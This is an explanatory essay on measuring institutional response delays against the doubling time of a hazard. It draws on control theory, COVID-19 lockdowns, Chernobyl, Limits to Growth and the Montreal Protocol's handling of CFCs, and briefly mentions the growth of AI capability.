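# Institutional response lag measured against how fast a hazard grows

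## What does it mean to measure a delay against the speed of a hazard?

A government's ten-year delay in acting on a danger is hard to judge without knowing how much the danger grew in that time. In ten years, a harbour that silts up by a centimetre a year loses ten centimetres of depth, while a weed that doubles its area every summer spreads from one square metre to about a thousand. Climate scientists, writers on technology law and computer modellers of the world economy have argued that a delay is long or short only in relation to the speed of the hazard, or to the time remaining before its harm becomes irreversible. They differ in what they compare the delay with.

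### The terms

The *response lag* is the time from the first usable evidence of a hazard to the moment a countermeasure takes effect. For example, a slow leak under a bathroom floor rots the floorboards until someone fixes it. A brown stain appears on the ceiling below, but nobody notices it for two weeks (the *detection lag*). The household then argues for a week about whether to call a plumber (the *decision lag*), and the plumber cannot come until the Thursday after next (the *implementation lag*).

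The *doubling time* of a growing quantity is the time it takes to become twice as large. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) approximates it as 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so money growing at 7% a year doubles in about ten years. The *lag ratio* is the response lag divided by the doubling time, and it gives the number of doublings that happen before the response takes effect. If someone forgets a 7% loan for twenty years, the debt doubles about twice, so the lag ratio is about two and the debt is about four times what it was.

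The same book retells a French children's riddle that illustrates most of the remaining terms. A water lily doubles in size every day and will cover a pond in 30 days, choking everything else in the water. The owner decides to leave it alone until it covers half the pond, which happens on day 29. The *time left* is how long remains before the harm becomes irreversible if nobody acts, in this case one day. *Headroom* is the number of doublings between the level at which someone detects the hazard and the level at which its harm becomes irreversible. The headroom is one doubling if the owner notices the lily when it covers half the pond, and ten if the owner notices it on day 20, when it covers about a thousandth.

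Headroom is measured from detection, so the decision and implementation lags have to fit inside it. A long detection lag reduces the headroom, because the hazard keeps doubling before anyone notices it. Doubling the pond's area gives the owner only one more day.

*Momentum* is the growth or harm that continues after a countermeasure has started to work, as a car rolls on after the driver brakes. Meadows and colleagues describe a simulation in which the world starts cutting its use of the insecticide DDT in 1970 and stops in 2000. The level of DDT in fish keeps rising for more than ten years after the cuts begin and doesn't return to its 1970 level until 1995. If people waited to cut DDT use until the level in fish looked bad, it would still rise for about another decade.

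### The basic sum

If a hazard grows at a steady rate, the response lag multiplies it by

growth factor = 2^(response lag ÷ doubling time)

The lag ratio is the lag divided by the hazard's doubling time, and during the lag the hazard grows by a factor of 2 raised to that ratio. If the hazard doubles every ten years, a one-year lag gives 2 to the power 0.1, so the hazard is about 7% larger when the response arrives. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles three and a third times in that year and reaches about ten times its original size.

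The second figure is the doubling time of AI time horizons, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts at about 3.6 months on the largely software tasks of METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons measure capability, not harm. Their growth worries people largely because of doubts about *alignment*, the degree to which an AI system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend. For example, a taxi driver who takes a longer route to the airport to run up the meter is poorly aligned with the passenger, even though they reach the airport.

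The population figures in this table are from Meadows and colleagues; the growth columns apply the formula.

| Growing quantity | Doubling time | Growth during a one-year lag | Growth during a ten-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population, 1650 | nearly 250 years | 0.3% | 3% |
| World population, 1970 | 33 years | 2% | 23% |
| Savings at 7% a year | 10 years | 7% | twofold |
| AI time horizon, 2026 | 3.6 months | tenfold | about ten-billion-fold |

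World population grew faster than exponentially between 1650 and 1970 because its growth rate also rose. An institution that took ten years to respond to population growth would have faced 3% more people at the 1650 growth rate and 23% more at the 1970 rate. The bottom right-hand cell is a calculation, not a forecast. At a lag ratio of 33, growth will hit some limit or change character long before the response arrives, and the formula will then stop applying.

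### Two yardsticks

A delay can be measured in doubling times, which shows how much worse the hazard gets while an institution decides what to do, or against the time left, which shows whether action can still work. When growth is steady, the two measures are connected, because the time left at detection equals the headroom (the number of doublings remaining) multiplied by the doubling time. If the lily owner notices the problem on day 20 and needs five days to find someone with a boat, the delay uses five of the ten remaining doublings, which is also five of the ten remaining days.

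The yardsticks give conflicting results when the hazard is already close to its threshold or has no threshold. Suppose a family's debt grows at 7% a year and stands at 95% of the level at which the bank takes the house. If the family does nothing for a year, the lag ratio is only 0.1 and the debt grows by 7%, but they lose the house because the headroom was about 0.07 of a doubling. Now suppose that someone's junk mail doubles every month. After a year the lag ratio is twelve and there is about four thousand times as much junk mail, but that person can still delete it all in an afternoon.

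A slow-growing hazard can be more urgent than a fast-growing one if it is closer to its threshold, so doubling time alone does not show how urgent a hazard is. Doubling time is easier to estimate than time left, however, because a rough figure takes only a handful of measurements. Estimating time left also requires knowing where the threshold is, which people sometimes learn only after crossing it.

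### Overshoot

For *The Limits to Growth*, a report to the Club of Rome, Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer model of population, industrial capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. In most runs, the system exceeded its limits and then collapsed. They attribute this *overshoot* to a combination of growth, a limit and delayed feedback. Growth produces further growth, because more people have more children and more factories build more factories. Scarcity and pollution slow this growth, but only after a delay. A newborn takes about fifteen years to become a possible parent, and some carcinogens take up to twenty years to show their effect. By the time scarcity and pollution are severe enough to stop growth, the system has already passed its limits.

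A population can overshoot its limit and then settle back, perhaps after some oscillation. The delay does lasting harm only if the overshoot lowers the limit itself, as when deer without predators overgraze their range until the soil erodes and the range supports fewer deer than before.

*The Limits to Growth* states that delays have serious effects only when a system is changing fast. A driver can manage the short delay between seeing the road and the car's response by not going too fast. If the driver is blindfolded and steers by a passenger's instructions, the delay is much longer, and the only safe response is to slow down. Engineers have since worked out exactly what a controller can and cannot do with late information. Meadows and colleagues add that political and social institutions change slowly, and almost never in anticipation of a need. Meanwhile, the third billion of world population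 took 30 years to arrive, and the fourth was on course to take less than 20.

One run of the model shows how little time extra resources add when use grows exponentially. The team doubled the stock of natural resources, which was already generous at 250 years' supply at 1970 rates of use. A few more years of industrial growth used up the addition, and the collapse came from pollution instead.

The model has obvious weaknesses as a forecast. It assumes that social behaviour follows its historical patterns, so no society in it ever learns to respond faster, and the team wrote repeatedly that none of the runs was a prediction. The argument about delay rests on far fewer assumptions than the model, but it does assume that growth continues until the feedback arrives. If growth slows for some other reason first, a long lag may do no harm.

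### The pacing problem

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on what its editors call the *pacing problem*: technology speeds up while legislatures, regulators and courts stay slow or get slower. In one example, the US Congress passed a statute that tied the duties of polluted areas to the existing standard for ground-level ozone, a component of smog, but also required the regulator to keep revising that standard.

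Courts have the same trouble. In 2001, a US appeals court ruled on Microsoft's alleged anticompetitive conduct from six years earlier, and the judges remarked that six years seemed an eternity in the computer industry. Computing power was doubling roughly every two years, so the lag ratio was three.

This comparison of speeds does not show whether the gap does damage that a later ruling could not repair. Andrew Askland's introduction to the volume edited by Marchant and colleagues touches on this question by considering whether law could wait until a technology nears application, when the facts are clearer. Askland answers that lawyers learn a subject more easily if they follow it from the start, and that early involvement can still alter a design. Once other systems depend on a technology, it becomes "locked in" and may be difficult or impossible to change. Askland also concedes that current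 legal conventions may be a poor guide for shaping future technology.

Lock-in is another term for a point of no return. But Askland does not say when it occurs or compare that date with the time a legislature needs to act. Without those two numbers, the complaint that "law lags technology" could apply equally to a catastrophe and to a nuisance.

### The emergency formula

Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, do put time left into the sum. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, goes on changing irreversibly. They define emergency as risk times urgency, where risk is the insurer's product of probability and damage, and urgency is the reaction time to an alert divided by the intervention time left to avoid a bad outcome:

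E = p × D × τ / T

Here τ is in effect the response lag and T the time left. If a fire engine needs ten minutes to arrive and the staircase will burn through in twenty, urgency (τ/T) is a half. If the staircase will burn through in five, urgency is two, and no one can escape by the stairs by the time the engine arrives. Lenton and colleagues write that "we have lost control" when τ/T exceeds one.

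The formula is a slightly odd definition. The product of probability, damage and τ/T rises smoothly through τ/T = 1, even though rescue stops being possible at that point, and it grows without bound as T approaches zero, even when the damage is modest. The ratio τ/T is more useful on its own, as a test of whether a response can arrive in time.

For climate tipping points, Lenton and colleagues argue that T, the time left to prevent tipping, could already have shrunk towards zero, while τ, the time needed to reach net zero emissions, is 30 years at best. Control over whether tipping happens might therefore already be gone. The estimate of T is a judgement based partly on observations, such as the retreat of ice in West Antarctica's Amundsen Sea embayment, which might have passed its tipping point, and partly on changes in expert opinion. Two decades earlier, the Intergovernmental Panel on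 Climate Change had considered such shifts likely only above 5 °C of warming. Its 2018 and 2019 reports suggested that some could happen between 1 and 2 °C, and the world had already warmed by about 1 °C. The margin shrank mostly because estimates of the threshold fell, and comparatively little because of warming in the meantime.

The article's carbon budget can be used to calculate a ratio that is easier to check. For an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C, the world could emit about 500 more gigatonnes of carbon dioxide, and it was emitting more than 40 a year. At 40 a year, the budget would last 12.5 years. Dividing a 30-year reaction time by 12.5 gives a ratio of 2.4. This overstates the problem considerably, because emissions would fall during the 30 years instead of stopping at the end. If they fell in a straight line from 40 to zero, they would total 600 gigatonnes, a fifth over the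 budget. However, thawing permafrost alone could reduce the budget by 100 gigatonnes.

Lenton and colleagues still see a point in acting after τ/T has passed one, because people may still have some control over how fast the damage happens. They estimate that the world might already be committed to about 10 metres of sea-level rise. That rise could take 10,000 years at 1.5 °C of warming, but less than 1,000 years above 2 °C. Cutting emissions too late to save the ice could therefore still give coastal cities ten times as long to move.

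## How long a delay can a growing hazard tolerate?

How long an institution can delay depends on how it responds. If it acts once, hard enough to stop the growth, it can be many doubling times late, as long as the hazard was small when someone noticed it. If it keeps adjusting its response based on out-of-date reports, a delay of one or two doubling times can make control impossible, however small the hazard was at first.

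### A single decisive response

For a hazard that grows at a steady rate,

time left = doubling time × log2(irreversible level ÷ detected level)

The logarithm is the headroom. For example, log2 of 32 is five doublings. With momentum included, the response comes in time if

headroom > (decision lag + implementation lag) ÷ doubling time + doublings lost to momentum

Suppose a waterweed doubles its area in a reservoir every three weeks, and a ranger notices it when it covers 2 hectares. At 64 hectares it will take so much oxygen from the water that a rare fish dies out. The weed will reach that size in five doublings, or 15 weeks. The water company takes two weeks to choose a herbicide and seven more to get a permit and spray, and in that time the weed doubles three times, to 16 hectares. The herbicide works slowly, so the weed doubles once more before it dies back. It peaks at 32 hectares,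 one doubling below the lethal size, and the fish survive.

The condition also works with the whole response lag, as long as headroom is measured from the hazard's level at the first usable evidence. If an aerial photograph had shown half a hectare of weed six weeks before the ranger noticed it, the headroom up to 64 hectares would be seven doublings. The response lag would be 15 weeks, giving a lag ratio of five. Momentum adds one more doubling, so the margin is again one doubling. Including the six weeks in the lag but measuring headroom from 2 hectares would count two doublings twice.

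Earlier detection and faster action are interchangeable here. Spotting the weed at one hectare instead of two gains three weeks, and so does issuing the permit three weeks sooner. A survey that could find a patch a tenth of the size would gain ten weeks.

### How much momentum adds

Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?*, fitted a simple epidemic model to the first outbreaks in China, Italy, France and the UK. In the model, the number of recorded active cases grew eightfold between lockdown and the peak in Italy (3 doublings) and tenfold in France (3.3 doublings).

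Much of this growth had already happened by the day of the lockdown but had not yet appeared in the reports. People usually took a test only once they had serious symptoms, and laboratories could take a week to report the result. Italy's figures ran about nine days behind its infections. Casella estimated a doubling time of 5.2 days for the period just before lockdown took effect, so the nine-day delay accounts for about 1.7 doublings. The other 1.3 come mainly from slow recovery, because patients remained in the count for about a month while new ones were added.

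The multiplier therefore already includes the measurement delay, so adding it again would overstate the danger. The multiplier leaves out the two to four days Casella allows for deciding on a measure and carrying it out.

Casella turns the multiplier into a rule for when to lock down. If a country has 8,000 intensive-care beds and 4% of active cases need one, the beds fill at 200,000 active cases. With a multiplier of eight, the country has to lock down at 25,000 active cases, or start deciding at about 17,000 if the decision takes three days. The multipliers are rough because Casella tuned the model by hand and it overestimated the French peak by around 15%.

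### When the response runs out of strength

The irreversible level sometimes depends on the institution as well as the hazard. In *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (2003) points out that a controller of limited strength can hold a growing process only up to a certain size. Suppose a park's rabbits increase by 10% a week and its wardens can shoot at most 60 a week. The wardens can reduce the population only if it is below 600, because a larger one adds more than 60 rabbits a week. Doubling the number of wardens raises the limit to 1,200, which allows a further delay of one doubling time, or about seven weeks.

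Stein's most serious example is the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, which exploded in 1986. At low power the reactor was unstable, because more steam in the core strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. The operators had withdrawn almost all the control rods, leaving six to eight in the core where the rules required 30, and had switched off circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically. When the power began to climb, the automatic controller drove in every available bank of rods at full speed. The rods were too few and too slow to stop the rise, and the power reached an estimated hundred times the reactor's rated capacity.

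Stein's estimated growth rate for the final surge implies a doubling time of 0.35 to 0.46 seconds. A ten-foot broomstick topples about as fast, and people can balance long sticks on their hands. The controller reacted to the signal in time but was no longer strong enough to reverse the growth.

### Steering by old reports

Many institutions adjust continually instead of acting once. Suppose the park wants to keep its rabbits at a number where routine shooting just matches births. Let x be the surplus above that number. Left alone, the surplus grows at a rate r. The wardens shoot extra rabbits in proportion to the surplus in their latest count, but the count is out of date by a time d:

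dx/dt = r x(t) − k x(t − d)

The left-hand side is the speed at which the surplus changes, and k, which engineers call the *gain*, is how strongly the wardens respond. If the count is up to date, any gain larger than r shrinks the surplus. With an old count and a large gain, the wardens keep shooting after the surplus has disappeared, and the population falls below the target. They then hold back for too long, and it rebounds. If the delay is long enough, each swing is larger than the last.

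A rough calculation shows where the limit lies. If the surplus changes slowly, the old count is roughly the current surplus minus the change since the count, or x(t) − d × dx/dt. Substituting this into the equation gives

(1 − k d) dx/dt = (r − k) x

When the gain k is larger than r, the surplus shrinks only if k × d is below 1, so k has to lie between r and 1/d. A longer delay d lowers 1/d towards r, and once d reaches 1/r, no gain meets both conditions.

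The approximation happens to give the exact answer at that point. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, prove that for a gain k above r, the system is stable only while the delay is shorter than

arccos(r/k) ÷ √(k² − r²)

No response gain can control the hazard once the delay reaches 1/r, where r is the hazard's growth rate. The doubling time is 0.693/r, so the delay has to be under about 1.44 doubling times.

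The formula also shows that wardens cannot make up for a late count by responding harder, because a stronger response tolerates less delay. If their gain is twice the growth rate, the count can be up to 0.87 of a doubling time old, but if it is ten times the growth rate, the limit falls to 0.21. A gain barely above the growth rate tolerates almost the full 1.44 doubling times but corrects slowly. With a gain 10% above the growth rate, the surplus would take ten doubling times to halve even if the counts were up to date.

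The wardens could tolerate a longer delay if they also reacted to the trend in the counts. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Loop Shaping*, lecture slides from Lund University, give r × d < 2 as an outer limit, which means a delay of less than about 2.9 doubling times. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, prove that there is a ceiling for all linear rules that stay the same over time, if the process grows exponentially when left alone and the rule has to work for every delay up to the ceiling. They warn that the rules that come closest to the ceiling may be too fragile to use. Rules that vary over time can avoid this limit altogether.

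Forecasting is another way to handle the delay. Kunisch and Rodrigues design a controller that predicts what state the system will be in when an action takes effect, and acts on that prediction. If the wardens know the growth rate, the delay and their own past orders, they can calculate how many rabbits there will be when the shooting starts. But errors in the count grow along with the rabbits. If the count misses five rabbits and the delay lasts four doublings, the wardens face 80 rabbits they had not planned for.

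### Leaving a margin for error

At the limit of stability, a small mistake is enough to lose control, so engineers want a much shorter delay than that limit allows. When someone balances a stick upright, for example, a shorter stick falls faster and leaves less time to react. Bernhardsson and Åström assume that human nerves take 0.07 seconds to respond and require the growth rate times the delay, r × d, to be below 0.3. Under those assumptions, the shortest stick a person can balance reliably is about half a metre long. A camera-guided machine with a delay of 0.02 seconds could balance a four-centimetre stick.

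A margin is necessary because feedback always makes some disturbances worse. Stein explains this with a result by Hendrik Bode. A controller that suppresses slow disturbances has to amplify faster ones, and if the process grows on its own, the controller amplifies more than it suppresses. Delay increases the amplification. According to *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020), the worst amplification is at least e^(r × d), the factor by which the hazard grows during the delay. If reports are one doubling time old, every linear controller at least doubles some disturbance.

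Aircraft designers faced this problem with the X-29, an experimental plane with forward-swept wings. Stein's rule of thumb is that the fastest changes a control system can follow accurately should be at least ten times as fast as the instability's growth. For the X-29, the ratio was less than seven. Several teams tried to design a controller with the standard safety margins and none succeeded, so the plane needed an exemption to fly.

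Casella applies a stricter condition to epidemics, based on Åström's *Limitations on Control System Performance* (2000). The condition keeps the worst amplification below two and allows for large uncertainty about how well the measures work. It requires the growth rate times the delay to be below 0.156, so the delay can be at most about 0.225 of a doubling time.

| What the controller has to achieve | Growth rate × delay, at most | Delay in doubling times, at most |
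|---|---|---|
| Stability only, reacting to the trend as well (Bernhardsson and Åström) | 2 | 2.9 |
| Stability only, reacting to the last report (Kunisch and Rodrigues) | 1 | 1.44 |
| Balancing a stick reliably (Bernhardsson and Åström) | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Coping with uncertain measures (Casella) | 0.156 | 0.225 |

In the four COVID-19 outbreaks, cases were doubling every 4.3 to 5.8 days shortly before lockdown took effect, and reports lagged by 9 to 12 days. The delay was therefore about 1.7 to 2.8 doubling times, roughly eight to twelve times the strictest limit. With a ten-day delay, fine adjustment would have been safe only if cases took at least 44 days to double. Casella calculates that the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, would have had to stay below about 1.1. Halving the delay would have raised that limit only to 1.2.

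### Does the limit apply to every policy?

Casella's condition comes from linear control theory, and the paper states that no theorem extends it to every possible policy. In *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, van Heusden, Stewart and colleagues (2023) explicitly contradict the condition. They simulated 400 versions of a COVID-19 epidemic, with reproduction numbers from 1.04 to 5.18 and delays of 4 to 28 days between infection and hospital admission. A simple controller tightened or loosened restrictions every two weeks according to the number of hospital cases. It kept infections below 550 in every run, whereas infections passed 13,500 in 40% of the runs with a fixed policy.

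The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the policies have different goals. Casella examines a policy that lets cases rise along a planned curve. During that rise, an excess of 100 cases over the plan becomes 200 after one doubling time. Van Heusden and colleagues examine a policy that holds cases constant, where restrictions have already brought growth to about zero. That corresponds to a reproduction number of 1, which is within Casella's limit of 1.1.

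Their controller also works with the logarithm of case numbers. On that scale, exponential growth is a straight line, and restrictions change its slope. Middleton and Miller show that a process that drifts like this, instead of compounding, has no maximum tolerable delay. The limit of 1.44 doubling times therefore depends on how the countermeasure works. It applies when wardens decide how many rabbits to shoot, because any surplus rabbits they miscount keep breeding, but it does not apply in the same way when they put out contraceptive bait, which changes the growth rate.

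Delay still makes outbreaks worse in these simulations. When van Heusden and colleagues cut the delay from 14 days to 2, a new outbreak caused 80% fewer infections and needed slightly milder restrictions. When the controller could change the rules only every four weeks, cases began to oscillate. The simulations assume that the strictest measures can stop the spread and that the government does what the controller prescribes, which a real cabinet might not do.

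*Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (Galante, Ravazzi and colleagues, 2022) compares basing interventions on new infections with basing them on hospital numbers. Hospital numbers are more reliable, but they arrive later, and the added delay can make the system unstable. Counts of new infections are more current, but authorities miss many cases, which can also cause instability.

### Why one strong early act tolerates more delay

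A decisive measure, once in force, does not depend on the latest report, so an old report cannot make it swing back and forth. Delay still lets the hazard grow, but headroom can absorb that growth. In the reservoir, the water company sprayed nine weeks, or three doubling times, after the ranger's report and still saved the fish. If it had instead tried to hold the weed at exactly 2 hectares by adjusting the dose to nine-week-old surveys, the delay would have been far over the limit of 1.44 doubling times. No amount of headroom would have made those adjustments stable, because the stability condition does not include headroom.

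The measure has to be strong enough to turn growth into decline. Casella estimates that the British lockdown brought the reproduction number down only to 0.97, and new cases levelled off instead of falling. A strong measure is also a needless expense if the hazard would have faded by itself. When the institution starts to relax the measure, it has to make fine adjustments again, and Casella singles out the reopening after lockdown as the time when delay matters most for them.

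Acting early can prevent more infections without increasing the total amount of restriction. Van Heusden and colleagues compared three simulated schedules that had the same average level of restrictions over 125 days and ended with the same number of current cases. Constant restrictions led to about 48,500 cumulative infections. Starting loose and tightening later led to about 95,200, and starting strict and relaxing later led to about 34,800.

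### Growth that speeds up

So far the doubling time has been constant. Suppose instead that the next doubling takes as long as the current doubling time, and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. Measured in current doubling times, all future doublings together take

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, an endless series of doublings fits into ten times the current doubling time. The total would be twenty times the current doubling time if each doubling took 5% less time than the last, and five times if each took 20% less.

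| Response lag, in current doubling times | Growth at a steady rate | Growth if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | twofold | twofold |
| 5 | 32-fold | about 96-fold |
| 9 | 512-fold | nearly four-million-fold |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | no finite value |

The last cell means only that the growth has to stop following this pattern before then. At a steady growth rate, more headroom can always make up for a longer lag, but under this kind of acceleration, no amount of headroom can make up for a lag of ten current doubling times. An institution with ten doublings of headroom has only 6.5 current doubling times to respond.

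Acceleration is hard to see early on because the second doubling takes only 10% less time than the first, a difference that noisy data can easily hide. After about seven doublings, the doubling time has halved, and so has the delay that a controller can tolerate, so an institution that was fast enough at the start can become too slow even if its response time stays the same.

### Getting the growth rate wrong

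An institution that misjudges the irreversible level by a factor of two has one doubling time more or less than it thought, however long it takes to respond. A mistake about the growth rate matters more the longer the lag. If the growth rate is 10% higher than people think, the hazard will be 7% larger than predicted when the response comes if the expected lag ratio is one, and twice as large as predicted if it is ten.

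Larger errors in the estimated doubling time quickly become serious. Suppose officials believe that cases double every six days, but they actually double every three. British advisers made an error in the same direction about COVID-19 in March 2020. If the response takes 12 days, the officials expect cases to quadruple, but cases rise sixteenfold, because halving the doubling time squares the growth factor. In the reservoir, the fish die if the weed doubles every two weeks instead of every three. The decision and implementation lags then take up 4.5 doublings and momentum adds one more, for a total of 5.5, which exceeds the headroom of five.

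Uncertainty about the growth rate is also a reason to expect a worse result than the central estimate. If the lag ratio is equally likely to be three or five, the hazard will grow either eightfold or 32-fold, for an average of twentyfold. The central estimate, a lag ratio of four, would give only sixteenfold growth.

### Growth that is linear or levels off

When a hazard grows by the same amount each year, the time left is the remaining distance divided by the yearly increase, and each year of delay uses up the same amount of that distance. Middleton and Miller's result for processes that drift also applies here, so a sufficiently gentle controller can cope with any delay.

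Doubling times are misleading for this kind of growth. If a tank holds one centimetre of water and fills by a centimetre a day, the water doubles in the first day. After ten days it will be 11 centimetres deep, but assuming it doubled every day would give a depth of more than ten metres.

Many hazards grow exponentially at first and then level off as they run out of room or of people to infect. If the ceiling is below the irreversible level, no delay is fatal. If it is above, and growth follows the standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, levelling off adds some extra time:

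extra time = doubling time × log2((ceiling − detected level) ÷ (ceiling − irreversible level))

The doubling time here is how long the hazard would take to double with unlimited room. Suppose the waterweed can never cover more than 128 hectares, twice the area that kills the fish. Its growth then slows as it approaches that limit, which gives the company just under three extra weeks, or about one doubling time. If the irreversible level were at 90% of the limit, the slowdown would add a little over three doubling times, or about ten weeks.

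Counting on this extra time is risky because the early part of the curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth. When the weed covers 2 of a possible 128 hectares, the shortage of room slows it by less than 2%. Casella's epidemic model omits levelling off for the same reason. Even the worst outbreaks in Western Europe were estimated to have infected less than 10% of the population after a few months, so most people had not yet been infected.

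## Why could the world take decades over the ozone layer?

Chemists warned in 1974 that a family of industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer. The first global limit on those gases came into force fourteen and a half years later, and ozone over Antarctica will probably not return to its 1980 level until the 2060s. The world could take this long largely because emissions stopped growing soon after the warning. It was also lucky that the chemistry of the gases allowed for delay, and nobody knew in 1974 how much delay was safe.

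### How CFCs destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) consist of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers used them in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they are stable and don't burn. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Sherwood Rowland listed how the lower atmosphere removes most gases. Sunlight breaks up coloured ones, rain washes out those that dissolve easily, and reactions in the oxygen-rich air destroy almost all that contain carbon-hydrogen bonds. CFCs survive in the lower atmosphere because they are colourless, barely dissolve and have no such bonds.

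CFCs eventually drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom and is then free to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules this way. The loss is much faster over Antarctica because the cold air there forms clouds whose particles help chlorine and bromine destroy ozone, according to the US weather and ocean agency (NOAA, 2026). With less ozone overhead, more of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer reaches the ground.

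### From warning to treaty

Rowland and Mario Molina, at the University of California, Irvine, published their warning in June 1974. Other scientists began studying it at once. Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist who later shared the Nobel Prize with them, saw a draft and immediately modelled how much ozone continued CFC use might destroy, according to ESA's *Paul J. Crutzen*. Counted from 1974, the detection lag was therefore close to zero, and almost all the delay was decision lag.

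| Date | Event | Years since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish | 0 |
| 1978 | The United States bans most CFC spray cans | 4 |
| May 1985 | Joe Farman and colleagues report the Antarctic ozone hole | 11 |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol | 13 |
| January 1989 | The Protocol comes into force | 14.5 |
| About 1994 | Chlorine from these gases peaks in the lower atmosphere | 20 |
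| 1996 | Developed countries end nearly all CFC production | 21.5 |
| About 2000 | Ozone-destroying gases peak in the Antarctic stratosphere | 26 |
| 2010 | Developing countries end nearly all CFC production | 35.5 |

The Montreal Protocol froze and then cut CFC production, gave developing countries later deadlines, and let governments tighten the limits as the science changed. Governments signed it before they had proof that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The research flights that supplied the strongest evidence were still under way over Antarctica at the signing, and the scientists announced their findings two weeks later.

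The response lag depends on which countermeasure counts. It was four years for the American spray-can ban, 14.5 for the first global limits and more than 35 for the phase-out in developing countries. The calculations below use 14.5 years.

### How many doublings was that?

The companies that made the two main gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12, reported that their output grew from about 150,000 tonnes in 1960 to 810,000 tonnes in 1974. It grew by nearly 13% a year, doubling every 5.7 years. At that rate, output would have doubled two and a half times during the lag and been nearly six times as large when the Protocol came into force.

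CFC output fell by about a fifth by 1980. *What would have unregulated CFCs done to the ozone layer?* (Newman et al., 2008) attributes the decline to the spray-can bans, which followed public alarm about the ozone layer, and adds that production had begun to rise again by 1980 as other uses grew. By 1987, output of the two main gases was back at roughly its 1974 level. The bans were not the only cause of the decline, because many consumers had already stopped buying spray cans and there was a recession in 1974 and 1975.

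| What is growing | Doubling time | Doublings in 14.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| CFC output, at its 1960–1974 rate | 5.7 years | 2.5 |
| CFC output, at 3% a year | 23 years | 0.6 |
| CFC output, as it turned out | no overall growth | about 0 |
| CFCs in the air, as it turned out | about 13 years | just over 1 |

The lag ratio is 2.5 at the growth rate people faced in 1974 and about zero at the rate that followed. The lower figure reflects a hazard that several governments and many shoppers had already begun to control, so it doesn't show that the delay was harmless. They acted on a theory, seven years before anyone reported an ozone hole, and this gave the slower global negotiations time to succeed.

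### Why the gases kept accumulating

The hazard could keep growing while CFC output stayed flat, because ozone loss depends on the total amount of chlorine in the stratosphere, not on how much gas escapes in a given year. CFCs build up as long as emissions exceed removal. CFC-11 lasts about 52 years in the atmosphere on average and CFC-12 about 100, so natural processes remove only about 2% of the CFC-11 and 1% of the CFC-12 each year.

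In 1974 the air held roughly eight years' worth of CFC emissions at that year's rate, because emissions had grown so fast that most of the gas was recent. Over the next fourteen years output stayed nearly constant, and the stock more than doubled. If emissions had stayed at the 1974 rate forever, the stock of CFC-12 would have levelled off at a hundred years' worth, about twelve times the 1974 amount. Molina and Rowland expected concentrations to reach 10 to 30 times their level at the time.

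By the late 1980s the air held about 17 years' worth of CFC-11 emissions and 22 years' worth of CFC-12. At those levels, natural removal offset about a third of yearly CFC-11 emissions and just over a fifth of yearly CFC-12 emissions. Emissions had to fall by about two-thirds for CFC-11 and nearly four-fifths for CFC-12 before the stocks would stop growing. The original Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve CFC production, which was not enough. Governments agreed on a full phase-out in 1990 and brought the date forward in 1992.

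Ozone-destroying gases over Antarctica did not peak until eleven years after the Protocol came into force. Old refrigerators and foam went on leaking, and air takes several years to travel from the ground to the polar stratosphere.

### The world avoided

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which production of ozone-destroying gases grew by 3% a year with no controls. Their model linked the chemistry of the stratosphere with its temperature and winds. They compared this world with two others, one with the actual controls and one with chlorine fixed at a low level. In the simulation without controls, the world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, relative to 1980.

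The losses were worst near the poles. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone barely changed before collapsing to almost nothing between 2052 and 2058. Air was rising faster over the tropics and cooling as it rose, until it was cold enough to form clouds like those over Antarctica, and reactions on the clouds destroyed ozone. With less ozone to absorb sunlight, the air cooled further and the destruction sped up.

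The simulated UV index at noon on a clear July day in the northern mid-latitudes, which include most of the United States and southern Europe, approached 15 by 2040 and passed 30 by 2065. Fair skin would then burn in about 5 minutes instead of 15. The ultraviolet light that damages DNA increased by about 550%.

The date of the collapse is approximate. The model took sea temperatures from another simulation, which left out the warming the extra CFCs would have caused. Newman and colleagues also point out that the model didn't allow for faster circulation shortening the lifetimes of CFCs. A simpler model did produce the same collapse.

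Without the Montreal Protocol, some places would have suffered severe ozone losses much earlier. Chipperfield and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, used observed weather to simulate the ozone layer without the treaty. In the simulation, a deep ozone hole opened over the Arctic in 2011, and by 2013 the Antarctic hole was 40% larger than the real one.

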